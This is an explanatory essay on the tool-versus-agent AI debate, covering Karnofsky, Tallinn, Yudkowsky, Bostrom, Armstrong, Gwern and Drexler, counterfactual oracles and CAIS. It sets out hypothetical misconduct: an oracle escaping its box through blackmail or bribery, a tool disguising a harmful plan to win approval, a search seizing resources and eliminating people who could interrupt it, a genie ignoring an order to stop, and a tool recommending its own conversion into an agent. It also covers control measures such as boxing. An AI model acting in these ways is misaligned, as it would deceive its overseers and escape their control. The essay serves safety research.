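# Karnofsky's tool AI proposal and the later debates over oracles, agents and AI services

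## The 2012 proposal and the first objections to it

Tool AI is a proposed form of advanced artificial intelligence that works out which action would best serve a stated goal and reports it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. An agent AI works out the best action and then takes it. Holden Karnofsky drew this distinction in 2011 and 2012 and argued that tools would be much safer. Researchers and writers on AI risk have debated ever since whether developers could keep a very capable system as a tool, and whether they would want to.

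In 2012, Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He later co-founded and ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It was concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

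By Karnofsky's summary, the institute expected an AGI to have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and to pursue the outcome with the highest number. Such a system would be able to reshape the world, and humans would be unable to stop it. A good result therefore depended on writing a utility function that matched what humans want, which the institute called a "Friendly" one. Karnofsky objected that he could find no published argument that an AGI had to maximise a utility function.

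### Google Maps and the two instruction sets

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model for tool AI. The program compares possible routes, scores each by factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky pointed out that the program has no overall quantity to maximise, so tricking anyone would serve no purpose.

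He then described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D. An agent then executes that action. A tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, giving the action, its likely intermediate effects, and other actions that score well. He called running a system this way "tool mode". Some software could already run either way. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily display its top candidates with a score beside each.

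Karnofsky distinguished a tool AI from an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In the institute's discussions, an oracle was usually an unfriendly maximiser that people kept in a "box" and questioned under guard. Another version wanted to be helpful because of its well-designed utility function, which he thought would be about as hard to write as a Friendly one. A tool, on his account, has no wants that people must restrain or perfect. It may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it does not mislead on purpose. A commenter in the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* compared a tool to a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the position of the largest. Whoever calls the function supplies the numbers and decides what to do with the result.

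The closest thing to an earlier discussion Karnofsky could find was an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. Yudkowsky argued that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, since ordinary software already searches through options and scores them without goals of its own.

### The program in pseudocode

The idea goes back to a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who thought well of the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published a call between them, in which Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, also took part, together with about six weeks of emails. Tallinn doubted that anyone could cleanly mark off a class of AIs that maximise nothing. Karnofsky answered with a sketch of a "Google Maps AGI", here slightly simplified:

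```
utility_function = work_out_what_user_wants(request)
best_score = minus infinity
for each plan in possible_plans:
    outcome = prediction_function(plan, data)
    score = utility_function(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_plan = plan
report(best_plan)
```

Karnofsky thought that only prediction_function had to do anything that people and computers could not already do in 2011. He pictured it as the human way of turning data into predictions, but with better hardware and far more data.

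Suppose a hospital manager asks this program to shorten the emergency department's wait, which averages 240 minutes. The program interprets the request as "save as many minutes as possible" and evaluates three plans.

| Plan | Predicted wait | Score (minutes saved) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Add nurses to the evening shift | 180 | 60 |
| B. Open a walk-in clinic for minor injuries | 150 | 90 |
| C. Turn away everyone who arrives after 6 p.m. | 40 | 200 |

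The loop starts with A as the best plan so far, replaces it with B, and then replaces B with C. The last line prints plan C and its predicted effects, which include many untreated patients. The manager sees that the program has misinterpreted the request, adds the condition that the hospital must treat everyone who comes, and runs it again. This time the program prints plan B.

Changing the last line from report(best_plan) to execute(best_plan) turns the tool into an agent. The calculation is the same and plan C still comes out best, but the hospital now closes at six. Karnofsky saw this one-line difference as an easy way to make an AI safe, while Tallinn's concern was that someone could easily undo it.

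### Five claims

The proposal contains five claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

1. **Reporting can be separated from acting.** Wherever the calculation is a distinct step, Karnofsky argued, programmers can follow it with a report, and this is true of most or all modern software. He suspected that intelligence itself works by scoring options before acting on any, though he was "not highly confident" of that.
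2. **A tool has no motive to deceive.** Neither of its two steps is an instruction to maximise something in the world, so to speak of it as "wanting" anything is "a category error".
3. **Tools are the default form of AI.** Practically all software can run as a tool and usually does, so this "ought to be our default picture" of AGI too.
4. **Tools would help solve the safety problem.** People could use a tool-AGI to think through Friendliness, perhaps well enough to make all earlier theory obsolete, and could test a utility function experimentally before building it into an agent.
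5. **The remaining danger is what people do with AI.** If somebody launches an agent to gain power, the remedy is security against such people. A theory of Friendliness would not help, because they would be unlikely to use it.

Karnofsky had already heard three objections in conversation. One came from people who expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and expected such a program to end up as an agent. He replied that self-improving algorithms had so far produced few "explosions" in software, and that developers could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool at the end. He also thought that a program able to improve itself in the relevant way would probably be a strong AGI already, and useful as a tool without improving itself further.

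Others objected that a system that must gather information before it can score its options is already acting in the world. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as given, perhaps with a short list of safe ways to fetch more. Where more data would help, the tool can print a proposal for collecting it. People could relax their review of such proposals one field at a time, once experience had shown that the process worked.

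The third objection was that rival teams would build agents in a race for power. Karnofsky did not deny this, but argued that a programmer who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and would be unlikely to slow the project down to add a theory of Friendliness. This is a fair point against the institute's plan, but a weak defence of the third claim, because it leaves open how often people will prefer agents.

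### Tallinn's master program

In an email of 13 May 2011, Karnofsky agreed that the tool he had in mind would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the tool itself.

Tallinn thought the line between these dangers was thin. Somebody only had to connect the tool to what he called a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. For the hospital it would take three lines:

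```
repeat forever:
    plan = tool("shorten the wait")
    execute(plan)
```

Tallinn gave the example of a master program that repeatedly asks a tool which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The tool only reports answers, but together the program and the tool form an agent. The program could also ask the tool for improvements to its code and install them. He thought this made tools inherently unstable, whatever their designers intended.

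Karnofsky first responded that Google Maps does not drive a car unless its owner connects the two, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". That no longer holds for software in general, and he soon conceded part of the point. Tallinn, using a classification from a forthcoming book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, asked whether it would be trivial to extend the tool into a system that acts on its own. Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely", with some doubt because a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded human.

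A system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described much the same path from daily work. A script begins by answering a question, and once it does so reliably, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator does this because they are tired of pressing the button, not out of malice or recklessness.

Tallinn added that if several groups owned such systems, competition would press each of them to sharpen its predictions, cut the time its system spent waiting for humans, and sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure, especially towards sabotage, but thought it mattered little. He argued that the first unscrupulous owner would probably win within days by having the tool design superweapons, and would have every reason not to let the system loose. His answer depends on a single tool being powerful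 enough to decide the contest almost at once. Where many owners compete for years over ordinary business, waiting for humans puts an owner at a disadvantage, and later writers based their case for agents on this disadvantage.

In their emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about whether prediction_function would be free of side effects. Tallinn called it a rug under which all the potential problems had been swept, and asked what would stop the system from seizing more resources to answer a very hard question. Karnofsky considered it only a formula for turning data into a forecast, and noted that people often predict the results of actions without taking them. At the end of the exchange, Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position as near-certainty that the first AGI would be a tool, would have no side effects, and would never help to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of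 all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky replied that the summary was not exactly his view, but close enough for the time being.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered for the institute later in 2012. He listed four components of the sketch that nobody had explained: understanding what the user wants, predicting the effects of a plan, finding a good plan without trying them all, and explaining that plan. The pseudocode hides the search problem by looping through every possible plan, which no real program could do. Even Google Maps does not check every route. Practical searches take shortcuts, so the plan they produce depends on the shortcuts as well as on the score.

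He also doubted that human-style prediction on faster hardware would be enough. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and purpose-built software to prove that a Rubik's Cube can be solved from any position in 20 moves or fewer. A planner that could outperform humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it would be very different from a fixed formula.

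The problem of explaining an AI's recommendations troubled him most. The true explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A medical AI might print a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and its users could not work out whether the protein would fold as predicted. They would have to trust the answer without checking it or demand plans that people can understand. To produce such plans, the designers need a rule for what counts as a good report, and the obvious rules fail.

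In the hospital example, suppose the program is scored on how accurate the manager's beliefs turn out to be after reading its report. It could report that nothing will help and the wait will stay at 240 minutes. The manager would then give up, the wait would stay at 240, and the program would get a perfect score. An honest report on plan B would probably score lower, because nobody can forecast the effect of a new clinic to the minute.

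Suppose instead that the score is the number of minutes saved after the manager has read the report and acted on it. An honest account of plan C now scores 0 because the manager refuses the plan, while an honest account of plan B scores 90. If plan C is described as "streamline evening admissions" and the manager signs, it scores 200. The same loop as before therefore selects the misleading report, without any intent to deceive.

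This damages the second claim, though how badly depends on a detail of the design. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that prediction_function could predict either what happens if people carry out the plan or what happens if the program outputs it. The first is the most natural reading of Karnofsky's sketch, which doesn't score the report and so doesn't reward a misleading one. Misleading reports could be rewarded if the score included the report's effect on its reader. Yudkowsky argues that designers would find it hard to keep that effect out of the score for plans too complicated to check.

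Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) made the same point more forcefully. Armstrong argued that a superintelligent tool's plans would be long sequences of emails, payments and commands, so the people judging them would depend entirely on the tool's summaries. Safety would then depend on the rule for a good summary, as the institute had said it depended on the Friendly utility function. People could not choose that rule by comparing sample summaries, because they would not know what the samples summarized. He concluded that a tool was slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much". A commenter objected that Karnofsky probably had in mind something more transparent and less powerful. That is a reasonable reading of the Google Maps example, but it is harder to reconcile with a machine that designs superweapons.

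Yudkowsky attacked two of the other claims more briefly. He observed that most software does not make suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car applies its stability control automatically, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the programs that offer them a choice and forget the rest. He also objected to the idea of using a tool to solve the safety problem, arguing that an AI that could reliably answer "What AI should we build?" would already contain most of the solution.

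### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied that developers of ordinary software had already handled these difficulties, and he asked why AGI should be different. He could not have understood a printout of Google Maps' internal calculations, but the route map showed him what the program predicted and roughly why. Developers had consistently built interfaces of this kind and improved their programs through trial and error. He thought this approach was both safer and faster than trying to prove a design safe before running it.

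Yudkowsky distrusted the analogy with Google Maps. He argued that Google Maps was far less complex than the human brain, and that even the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 algorithms and gave no clear reason for its recommendations. Karnofsky guessed that the program's makers did have good ways of seeing why it recommended a film, but neither he nor Yudkowsky produced evidence on this.

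Karnofsky attributed the remaining disagreement to differing intuitions about a technology whose details nobody yet knew, and saw no clear way to settle it. He admitted that he had had limited success in defining a tool precisely, but still believed that tools would be the quicker route to a useful AGI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) listed the risks of advanced AI first. He had assumed that experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, and had thought the difference between tools and agents was a good candidate, but getting to know the researchers changed his mind.

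## Bostrom's oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, and the work on safe oracles

Tallinn took his classification from a forthcoming book, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which came out three years after his emails with Karnofsky. In it, Bostrom asked how people might control a machine with far greater general intelligence than their own, and devoted a chapter to four types they might build. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out one high-level command and waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own towards broad and possibly very long-range aims. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals.

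Suppose a health ministry wants to end malaria.

| Type | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers the question "How could we end malaria?" | Read the answer and decide whether to follow it |
| Genie | Develops and distributes a vaccine on command, then stops | Give the command |
| Sovereign | Works on malaria unasked, as part of a standing aim to improve health, then moves on to other diseases | Set the aim at the start |
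| Tool | Searches for the plan that scores best on some measure, such as fewest infections, and displays it | Choose the measure and judge the plan |

The oracle and the tool do nearly the same thing for the ministry, and Bostrom let the two types overlap. He called a pocket calculator a narrow oracle that is also a tool. A general oracle might instead be an agent that has its own goals but is restricted to answering questions.

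Bostrom presented the tool as someone else's suggestion and credited "Karnofsky (2012)" in a note. In the bibliography, this is a comment Karnofsky posted under Yudkowsky's reply on 1 August 2012, not the essay itself. The chapter's examples of tools are a flight control system, a virtual assistant and a spreadsheet. It leaves out Karnofsky's Google Maps example and his two instruction sets.

### Why the safest type is hard to name

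Bostrom thought that the types could largely emulate one another. The ministry could get a genie's results from an oracle by asking for step-by-step instructions and following them, or by asking for a genie's source code. Even an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could supply the code if someone asked whether each symbol in turn was a zero. A genie that only ever receives commands to answer questions is in effect an oracle. A sovereign could aim to do whatever people would have commanded a genie to do. Tallinn's master program similarly turned a tool into an agent by executing the tool's answers.

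The types therefore differ mainly in the safeguards that people can apply. Boxing confines a system so that it can affect the world only through an approved channel, and domesticity gives it goals that limit the scope of its activities. Both work for an oracle. A genie is harder to box because it must act in the world, and neither method suits a sovereign. Bostrom thought that being able to give a genie new commands was a largely illusory advantage, because the genie would ignore an order to stop if carrying out the first command had become its final goal.

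On these grounds, an oracle is safer than a genie, and a genie is safer than a sovereign. Bostrom hesitated to rank them on these grounds alone, because an oracle or a genie gives enormous power to whoever controls it. Designers could instead build a sovereign that favoured no person or group and resisted attempts to change its aims. He also saw a risk in goals such as "minimise your impact on the world", because a system with that goal ranks outcomes differently from its owners.

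Bostrom's concern about the operator matches Karnofsky's fifth claim, that the remaining danger is what people do with AI. A sovereign that nobody can redirect would address this concern, but its designers would have to get its aims right on the first attempt, which is the problem Karnofsky hoped tools would avoid.

### The argument from search

Karnofsky had reasoned from the safety of ordinary software. Bostrom thought such software was safe because it can do so little, which would make it a poor model for a superintelligence. Programs often fail to do what their programmers intended, but their limited power makes the failures survivable. He allowed a possible exception for software close to powerful weapons, such as the American warning system that falsely reported a Soviet attack in 1979.

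Bostrom thought it infeasible to keep every program weak and write a separate one for each task, because a modern economy contains too many tasks and some would change before the programmers had finished. Software that learned new tasks by itself would have great advantages, especially if it could write software.

Bostrom granted that ordinary programs are also safe because they lack ambition. A spreadsheet adds up a column without wanting anything, and he asked why a far more intelligent program could not produce plans in the same way. This is the closest he came to Karnofsky's proposal. His answer depended on how the program would find its plans. In traditional programming, somebody understands the task well enough to write out every step. When nobody knows the steps, a programmer can write a formal test of success and have the program search for something that passes it.

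A powerful search may find a plan that passes its test but is disastrous. If the test is the number of malaria infections in ten years, a plan that kills everyone would score perfectly because nobody would be left to infect. A genie would carry out that plan, whereas a tool would only display it, but the ministry might still follow a plan whose harm was less obvious. Bostrom conceded that a user might notice the flaw, depending on how understandable the output was and which consequences it described. A second program could check the plans, but it would need to be another superintelligent oracle, which people would also have to trust.

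He supported this step with experiments on evolved hardware, in which a program generates circuit designs and tests them on a physical board. One search found a circuit that could distinguish between frequencies without a clock, a component engineers normally consider necessary. Some of its essential parts were not connected to the input or output pins and worked through side effects such as electromagnetic coupling. Another search had to produce an oscillator, which generates a regular signal, without a capacitor. The researchers first concluded that the winning design "should not work". It used the circuit board's tracks as a radio aerial to pick up signals from nearby personal computers, then amplified them.

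These searches satisfied their tests in ways nobody had foreseen, without needing intelligence or a motive. They are weaker evidence about Karnofsky's program, which would score plans by predicting their results rather than by trying them out. The oscillator could exploit the laboratory's computers because it was physically in the laboratory. A search that relies on predictions can exploit only what the predictions cover, though that includes any mistakes in them.

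Bostrom also worried about how the program would run its search. A program cannot check every possible malaria plan, so it must decide where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing time, which is already a kind of planning. A sufficiently capable program might find that the best search begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it.

This is a more serious objection to Karnofsky's first claim, that reporting can be separated from acting. Changing the last line of a program to "report" does not prevent harm that happens before the program reaches that line. Tallinn had raised the same possibility in 2011, and Bostrom explained how it might come about. But the program would also need a way to affect things outside the computer it runs on. Bostrom gave no example of a search that had done anything similar, and said that existing searches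 were too weak to find such plans.

Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent on purpose. If its designers kept its values separate from its beliefs, people would know where to inspect the values and could predict something about its behaviour. This assumes that designers can separate the two cleanly. He noted that some neural networks represent information in ways that do not match human concepts.

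### Plans, messages and lists

Katja Grace led an online reading group on the book in 2014, and her notes in *Superintelligence 15* compare the four types by how far a system pursues goals and how much say people have in what it does. Most tools are under constant human direction, but she also imagined "autonomous tools", such as a program that keeps reading scientific papers and turning them into accurate, engaging books. It would run unsupervised without aiming at any particular result. She thought such tools were plausible only for a limited range of tasks.

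Grace also questioned whether a powerful tool would have to work by searching. A program could take someone's plan as input and describe its main consequences. It would select its output for accuracy, not for its effect on the world, and it might work by transforming its input rather than comparing many candidates. Bostrom's argument applies less clearly to such a program, though people would still have to think of the plans themselves.

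For tools that do search, Grace distinguished between searching for the plan that would work best if people followed it and searching for the most effective message. Disguising a repugnant plan would help only in the second search. The commenter on Karnofsky's essay who had asked what prediction_function predicts had drawn much the same distinction.

For tools that search for plans, this supports Karnofsky's second claim, that a tool has no motive to deceive. Grace acknowledged that a reader might still miss the harm in an honestly described plan. She also doubted that a genie's preview of its actions would help much if the genie misunderstood what people valued and did not know it. The genie would have to summarise a large and complicated future without knowing which details to point out.

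Stuart Armstrong expected even an honest tool to be hard to use. In *Tools versus agents*, he imagined asking one for ways to prevent human suffering. Its list might begin with killing everyone by engineered plague, then by nuclear weapons and nanobots, followed by the many ways of lobotomising everyone, and it might not include curing disease at all. Armstrong accepted that such a list would still be useful, because the designers would learn that they had stated the goal badly and could try again. This is close to the trial and error Karnofsky favoured, and it works as long as people can understand the plans and read them safely.

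Armstrong's later argument, in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), is harder to answer. He points out that a tool's plans can use any resource its owner has, including the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else available. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this indirectly, by having its owner consult the tool at every stage and always take its advice, which would have much the same effect.

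Grace's distinction does not help here, because the plan really would work best if people followed it. Tallinn's master program needed a person who wanted to build it, but in Armstrong's argument the tool itself recommends something similar. A commenter objected that a tool with a finite task, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping, would not create an agent that never stops. The reply was that telling the tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. The ministry could refuse any plan that gives the tool more control, but it would have to recognise plans that do so indirectly.

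### The counterfactual oracle

Unlike Karnofsky, researchers studying oracles often assumed that the system would have a motive to deceive. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined how to control and use an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke cited that paper in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for the ways an AI confined to answering questions might still get free, such as blackmail, bribery or answers with subtle effects on the world. They assumed that the oracle has unlimited intelligence, maximises its reward and can always find at least one answer that would lead to its release.

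Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer would remove the reward for manipulation, but also the reward for answering well. Armstrong and O'Rourke solved this by occasionally hiding an answer from everyone, which they called an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. The reward is:

```
R = I × S(F, o)
```

Here F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer. I equals 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score for reporting the value one actually expects. People read the answer only if there is no erasure, after the oracle has received 0 and shut down.

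Armstrong and O'Rourke specify only that erasures have a small probability. Suppose that probability is 1%, and the ministry asks what percentage of people will accept a new malaria vaccine. If nobody sees a forecast, 60% will. A published forecast of 60 would encourage a few more people, raising acceptance to 65%. A published forecast of 10 would frighten people so much that only 10% would accept. Let the score be 100 minus the squared error.

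| Forecast | Score if people read it and the oracle is always scored | Expected reward with 1% erasures |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 − 5² = 75 | 0.01 × (100 − 0²) = 1 |
| 10 | 100 − 0² = 100 | 0.01 × (100 − 50²) = −24 |

An ordinary oracle does best by answering 10, because this forecast makes itself true, while the counterfactual oracle does best by answering 60. If people read the counterfactual oracle's answer, its reward is 0 whatever they do, so it gains nothing by influencing them or persuading them to release it. It is scored only when nobody reads the answer, so its best answer is the value it expects F to have in that case. The 1% chance of being scored multiplies every expected reward equally and doesn't change which answer is best, but it means that only about one question in a hundred provides feedback for learning.

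Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. As intended, it had learned to predict what profits would be if its forecasts stayed hidden. The network was not capable of manipulation, so the experiment does not show whether the design would restrain a system that was.

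Forecasts of this kind are useful as warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. It also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

The design has a narrower use than Karnofsky's tool. The automatic system must be able to score an answer that nobody has read, so the ministry can ask whether a treatment will work only if it would test the treatment after an erasure. An answer to "How could we end malaria?" is much harder to score. Something would have to carry out the plan unread to score it by its effects, and that would give the oracle the influence that the design was meant to remove. The ministry also cannot put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might anticipate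 this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

The guarantee also requires that nothing can manipulate the automatic scorer and that the oracle cares only about the current question. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post announcing the work, asked whether this assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that designers give the oracle its reward function, so they can in theory limit it to one episode. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, however, argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they become blind to the consequences of their answers, and that training is unlikely to make them completely blind by default. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* objects that the design solves only some safety problems, so calling it "both safe and useful" is wrong or misleading.

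Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, comes closer to helping people choose a plan. It can only pick from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. To compare research projects, for instance, people could fund the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out. Because people read every answer, the oracle can still make a forecast come true by announcing it. It also cannot suggest a project that isn't on the list.

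## Can tools compete with agents? Gwern in 2016 and Drexler in 2019

Karnofsky attributed the building of agents to shortsighted greed, but the writer Gwern Branwen thought ordinary users would have sound reasons to want them. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised) quotes Karnofsky's Google Maps passage at length. Gwern argues that agents are worth more money than tools and, separately, that they become more intelligent.

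### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Gwern points out that if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up everything else can never make the program more than twice as fast.

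Made-up figures, not Gwern's, illustrate how the burden of review grows. Suppose a machine takes 60 seconds to work out each step of a job and a reviewer takes another 60 seconds to approve it.

| Machine's time per step | Steps an hour with the reviewer | Steps an hour without |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 30 | 60 |
| 6 seconds | 55 | 600 |
| 0.6 seconds | 59 | 6,000 |
| 0 seconds | 60 | Unlimited |

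With the reviewer in place, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the output, from 30 steps an hour to 60. Removing the reviewer doubles the output at the machine's original speed, but multiplies it by about 100 once the machine needs only 0.6 seconds per step. An employer might then prefer an agent that is somewhat worse at the job.

Reviewers can also add mistakes. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, they increasingly lost through their own errors, some as trivial as a misclick.

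Gwern argued more broadly that people usually want results, not advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination without driving there. He granted that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about hacking could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to remain. His argument counts against Karnofsky's third claim, that tools are the default form of AI, and extends Tallinn's remark about competition to everyday business.

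### Choosing actions as a source of intelligence

Gwern considered his second argument more important. People might accept a slower tool for the sake of safety, but a less intelligent tool would give worse advice. He offered a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can stop acting and report. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, and it shows only that an agent need not be worse. To show that agents are better, Gwern argued that the methods for choosing actions in the world can also choose how a system computes and what it learns from. He found such choices at five levels.

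| Where the choice happens | Example |
|---|---|
| Within a computation | A translation network concentrates on the words that matter most for the next part of its output |
| In training | A learned rule sets how large a correction the network makes after each batch of examples |
| In choosing data | An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat asks for more cats |
| In designing the network | A search program tries out designs with different layers and keeps those that perform best |
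| In the outside world | The Go program AlphaGo learns from the results of its own games |

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. Playing against itself then raised it from professional to superhuman level, because it could explore positions that never appeared in those records.

The gain from choosing data can be large. Gwern cites a result that, for simple problems, a learner needs a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε to reduce its error to ε, but only a number proportional to log(1/ε) if it picks the examples itself. Suppose researchers are looking for the smallest effective dose of a drug, somewhere between 0 and 100 milligrams, and each test shows whether a dose works. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, so after seven tests the range is less than 1 milligram wide. With random doses, the researchers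 would need a hundred tests or more.

However, the system does not have to carry out these tests itself. Karnofsky's tool could print "test 50 milligrams next" and wait for the researchers to do it. It would learn as much from seven tests as an agent would, only more slowly, so the argument about intelligence reduces to the argument about time in this case. The delay matters more for a robot arm learning to grip, another of Gwern's examples. Random movements almost never produce a successful grip, so the arm must make many attempts and adjust after each one. Nobody could approve every attempt, though the arm could practise in a simulation.

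### What counts as an agent

Gwern uses "agent" more broadly than Karnofsky did. A network that focuses on part of a sentence makes a choice, but that choice changes nothing outside the computation. Karnofsky's program could do this, choose its own training examples and run on a network that another program designed, and still end with report(best_plan). Only the last of Gwern's five levels requires acting on anything outside the computation, and AlphaGo's games were simulated. Gwern's second argument is therefore good evidence that developers will use reinforcement learning, but weak evidence that they must give the finished product control over anything.

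Gwern suggests that Google Maps is a "secret agent". Google presumably runs experiments on its users to increase visits to its site, and drivers who follow the directions change conditions on the roads. By this standard, few popular online services would count as tools.

Readers raised similar doubts in the comments on *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander's discussion of Eric Drexler's work. One objected that people who call a system an "agent" tacitly assume it has preferences about the real world. Another, David Krueger, who was studying the question for his doctorate, argued that a system can affect the world and learn from the results without trying to change the world to get better results later. He still thought researchers should consider whether such attempts could emerge by accident.

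These objections don't answer the economic argument, because waiting for a person's approval takes time whatever the system is called. A better reply is that much software stays passive because its users want it that way. A photo program could delete every blurred picture without asking, but many people would be furious. Review is worth the time when a good result depends partly on the user's own preference. The economic pressure toward agents that Gwern describes is greatest for work like trading, which consists of many fast steps with a measurable result.

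### Drexler's collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler gave a different reason to doubt that agents would outcompete tools. He is best known for his work on nanotechnology and wrote the report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed that general intelligence could belong to a large collection of AI services rather than to any single system, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

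A service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. It typically delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources, in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops. Acquiring more computers or preventing people from switching it off would not help it finish. The collection of services as a whole is general because some of them develop new services.

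Bostrom had worried that a powerful search might begin by seizing resources. Drexler replied that developers would optimise services for speed and cost, which would remove any computation that did not help with the task. The services' components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is persuasive where irrelevant planning only wastes time, but less so where a harmful shortcut would improve the service's score, because optimisation would then favour the shortcut.

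Drexler also thought AI could speed up its own development without any program rewriting itself. He reasoned that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. One service might look for better training methods while others design networks, assemble data and test the results. Developers would use the improvements to build better versions of all these services, and the cycle would repeat. He and Gwern cite some of the same research, including work by Barret Zoph and colleagues on automated network design. Gwern took it as a sign that agency makes systems more intelligent, and Drexler as a sign that AI can improve AI without a general-purpose agent.

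In Drexler's model, this process produces agents but does not depend on them to drive it. People learn a job by doing it, but a developer can train an AI system separately from using it. For example, a maker of self-driving cars can collect experience from the whole fleet, train new software centrally, test it and send every car a fixed version. The software acts in the world, but it does not design its successor. This partly answers Gwern's second argument, because a system can benefit from trying out actions in training without continuing to explore after its release. Drexler accepted that human-like learning might be essential for general intelligence, and that it would bring its own risks.

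### Designing a drug

Suppose a company wants a new malaria drug. Using the kinds of service Drexler lists, it could divide the work as follows.

| Service | Result | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A specification for a cheap pill that is safe in pregnancy | Whether this is what they want |
| Target search | Twenty proteins the parasite needs to survive | Which three to pursue |
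| Molecule design | 1,000 candidate molecules after a day of computing | Nothing at this stage |
| Prediction | The likely toxicity and cost of each molecule | How much risk to accept |
| Criticism | Faults that a separate system finds in the best 50 | Which five to make and test |
| Approval model | A warning if people would probably object to the planned trial | Whether to run the trial |

None of these services has the goal of ending malaria. The design service cannot start a trial or extend its own deadline, and the critic gains nothing if the designer's molecules succeed. If the company also needs forecasts of a rare side effect, development services can build and test a new predictor. People can also monitor which services call on which others. Drexler gives the example of a system that organises food production. It would not need a service for synthesising neurotoxins, so a request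 to that service could trigger a warning.

This arrangement reduces the delay from human review. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps at 0.6 seconds each, or 10 minutes with no review. If a person spends 60 seconds approving each step, the job takes nearly 17 hours. If people instead spend an hour choosing a plan and then let the services carry it out, it takes 70 minutes.

Drexler expected competition to push people to hand quick "tactical" decisions to machines. He saw little reason for them to give up strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice they receive. This is his best answer to Gwern's economic argument, but it works only if people can understand a plan in the time they have and can safely leave its individual steps unchecked.

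### Drexler and Karnofsky compared

| | Karnofsky's tool | Drexler's services |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | One program that can plan for many purposes | Many specialised services that use one another |
| Action | Reports a plan and leaves the action to people | May act, within limits on task, resources and time |
| Human decisions | The user judges each answer before acting on it | People set tasks, guide development and choose strategies |
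| Protection against deception | The program has no instruction to maximise anything in the world | Bounded tasks, and separate services that check one another |
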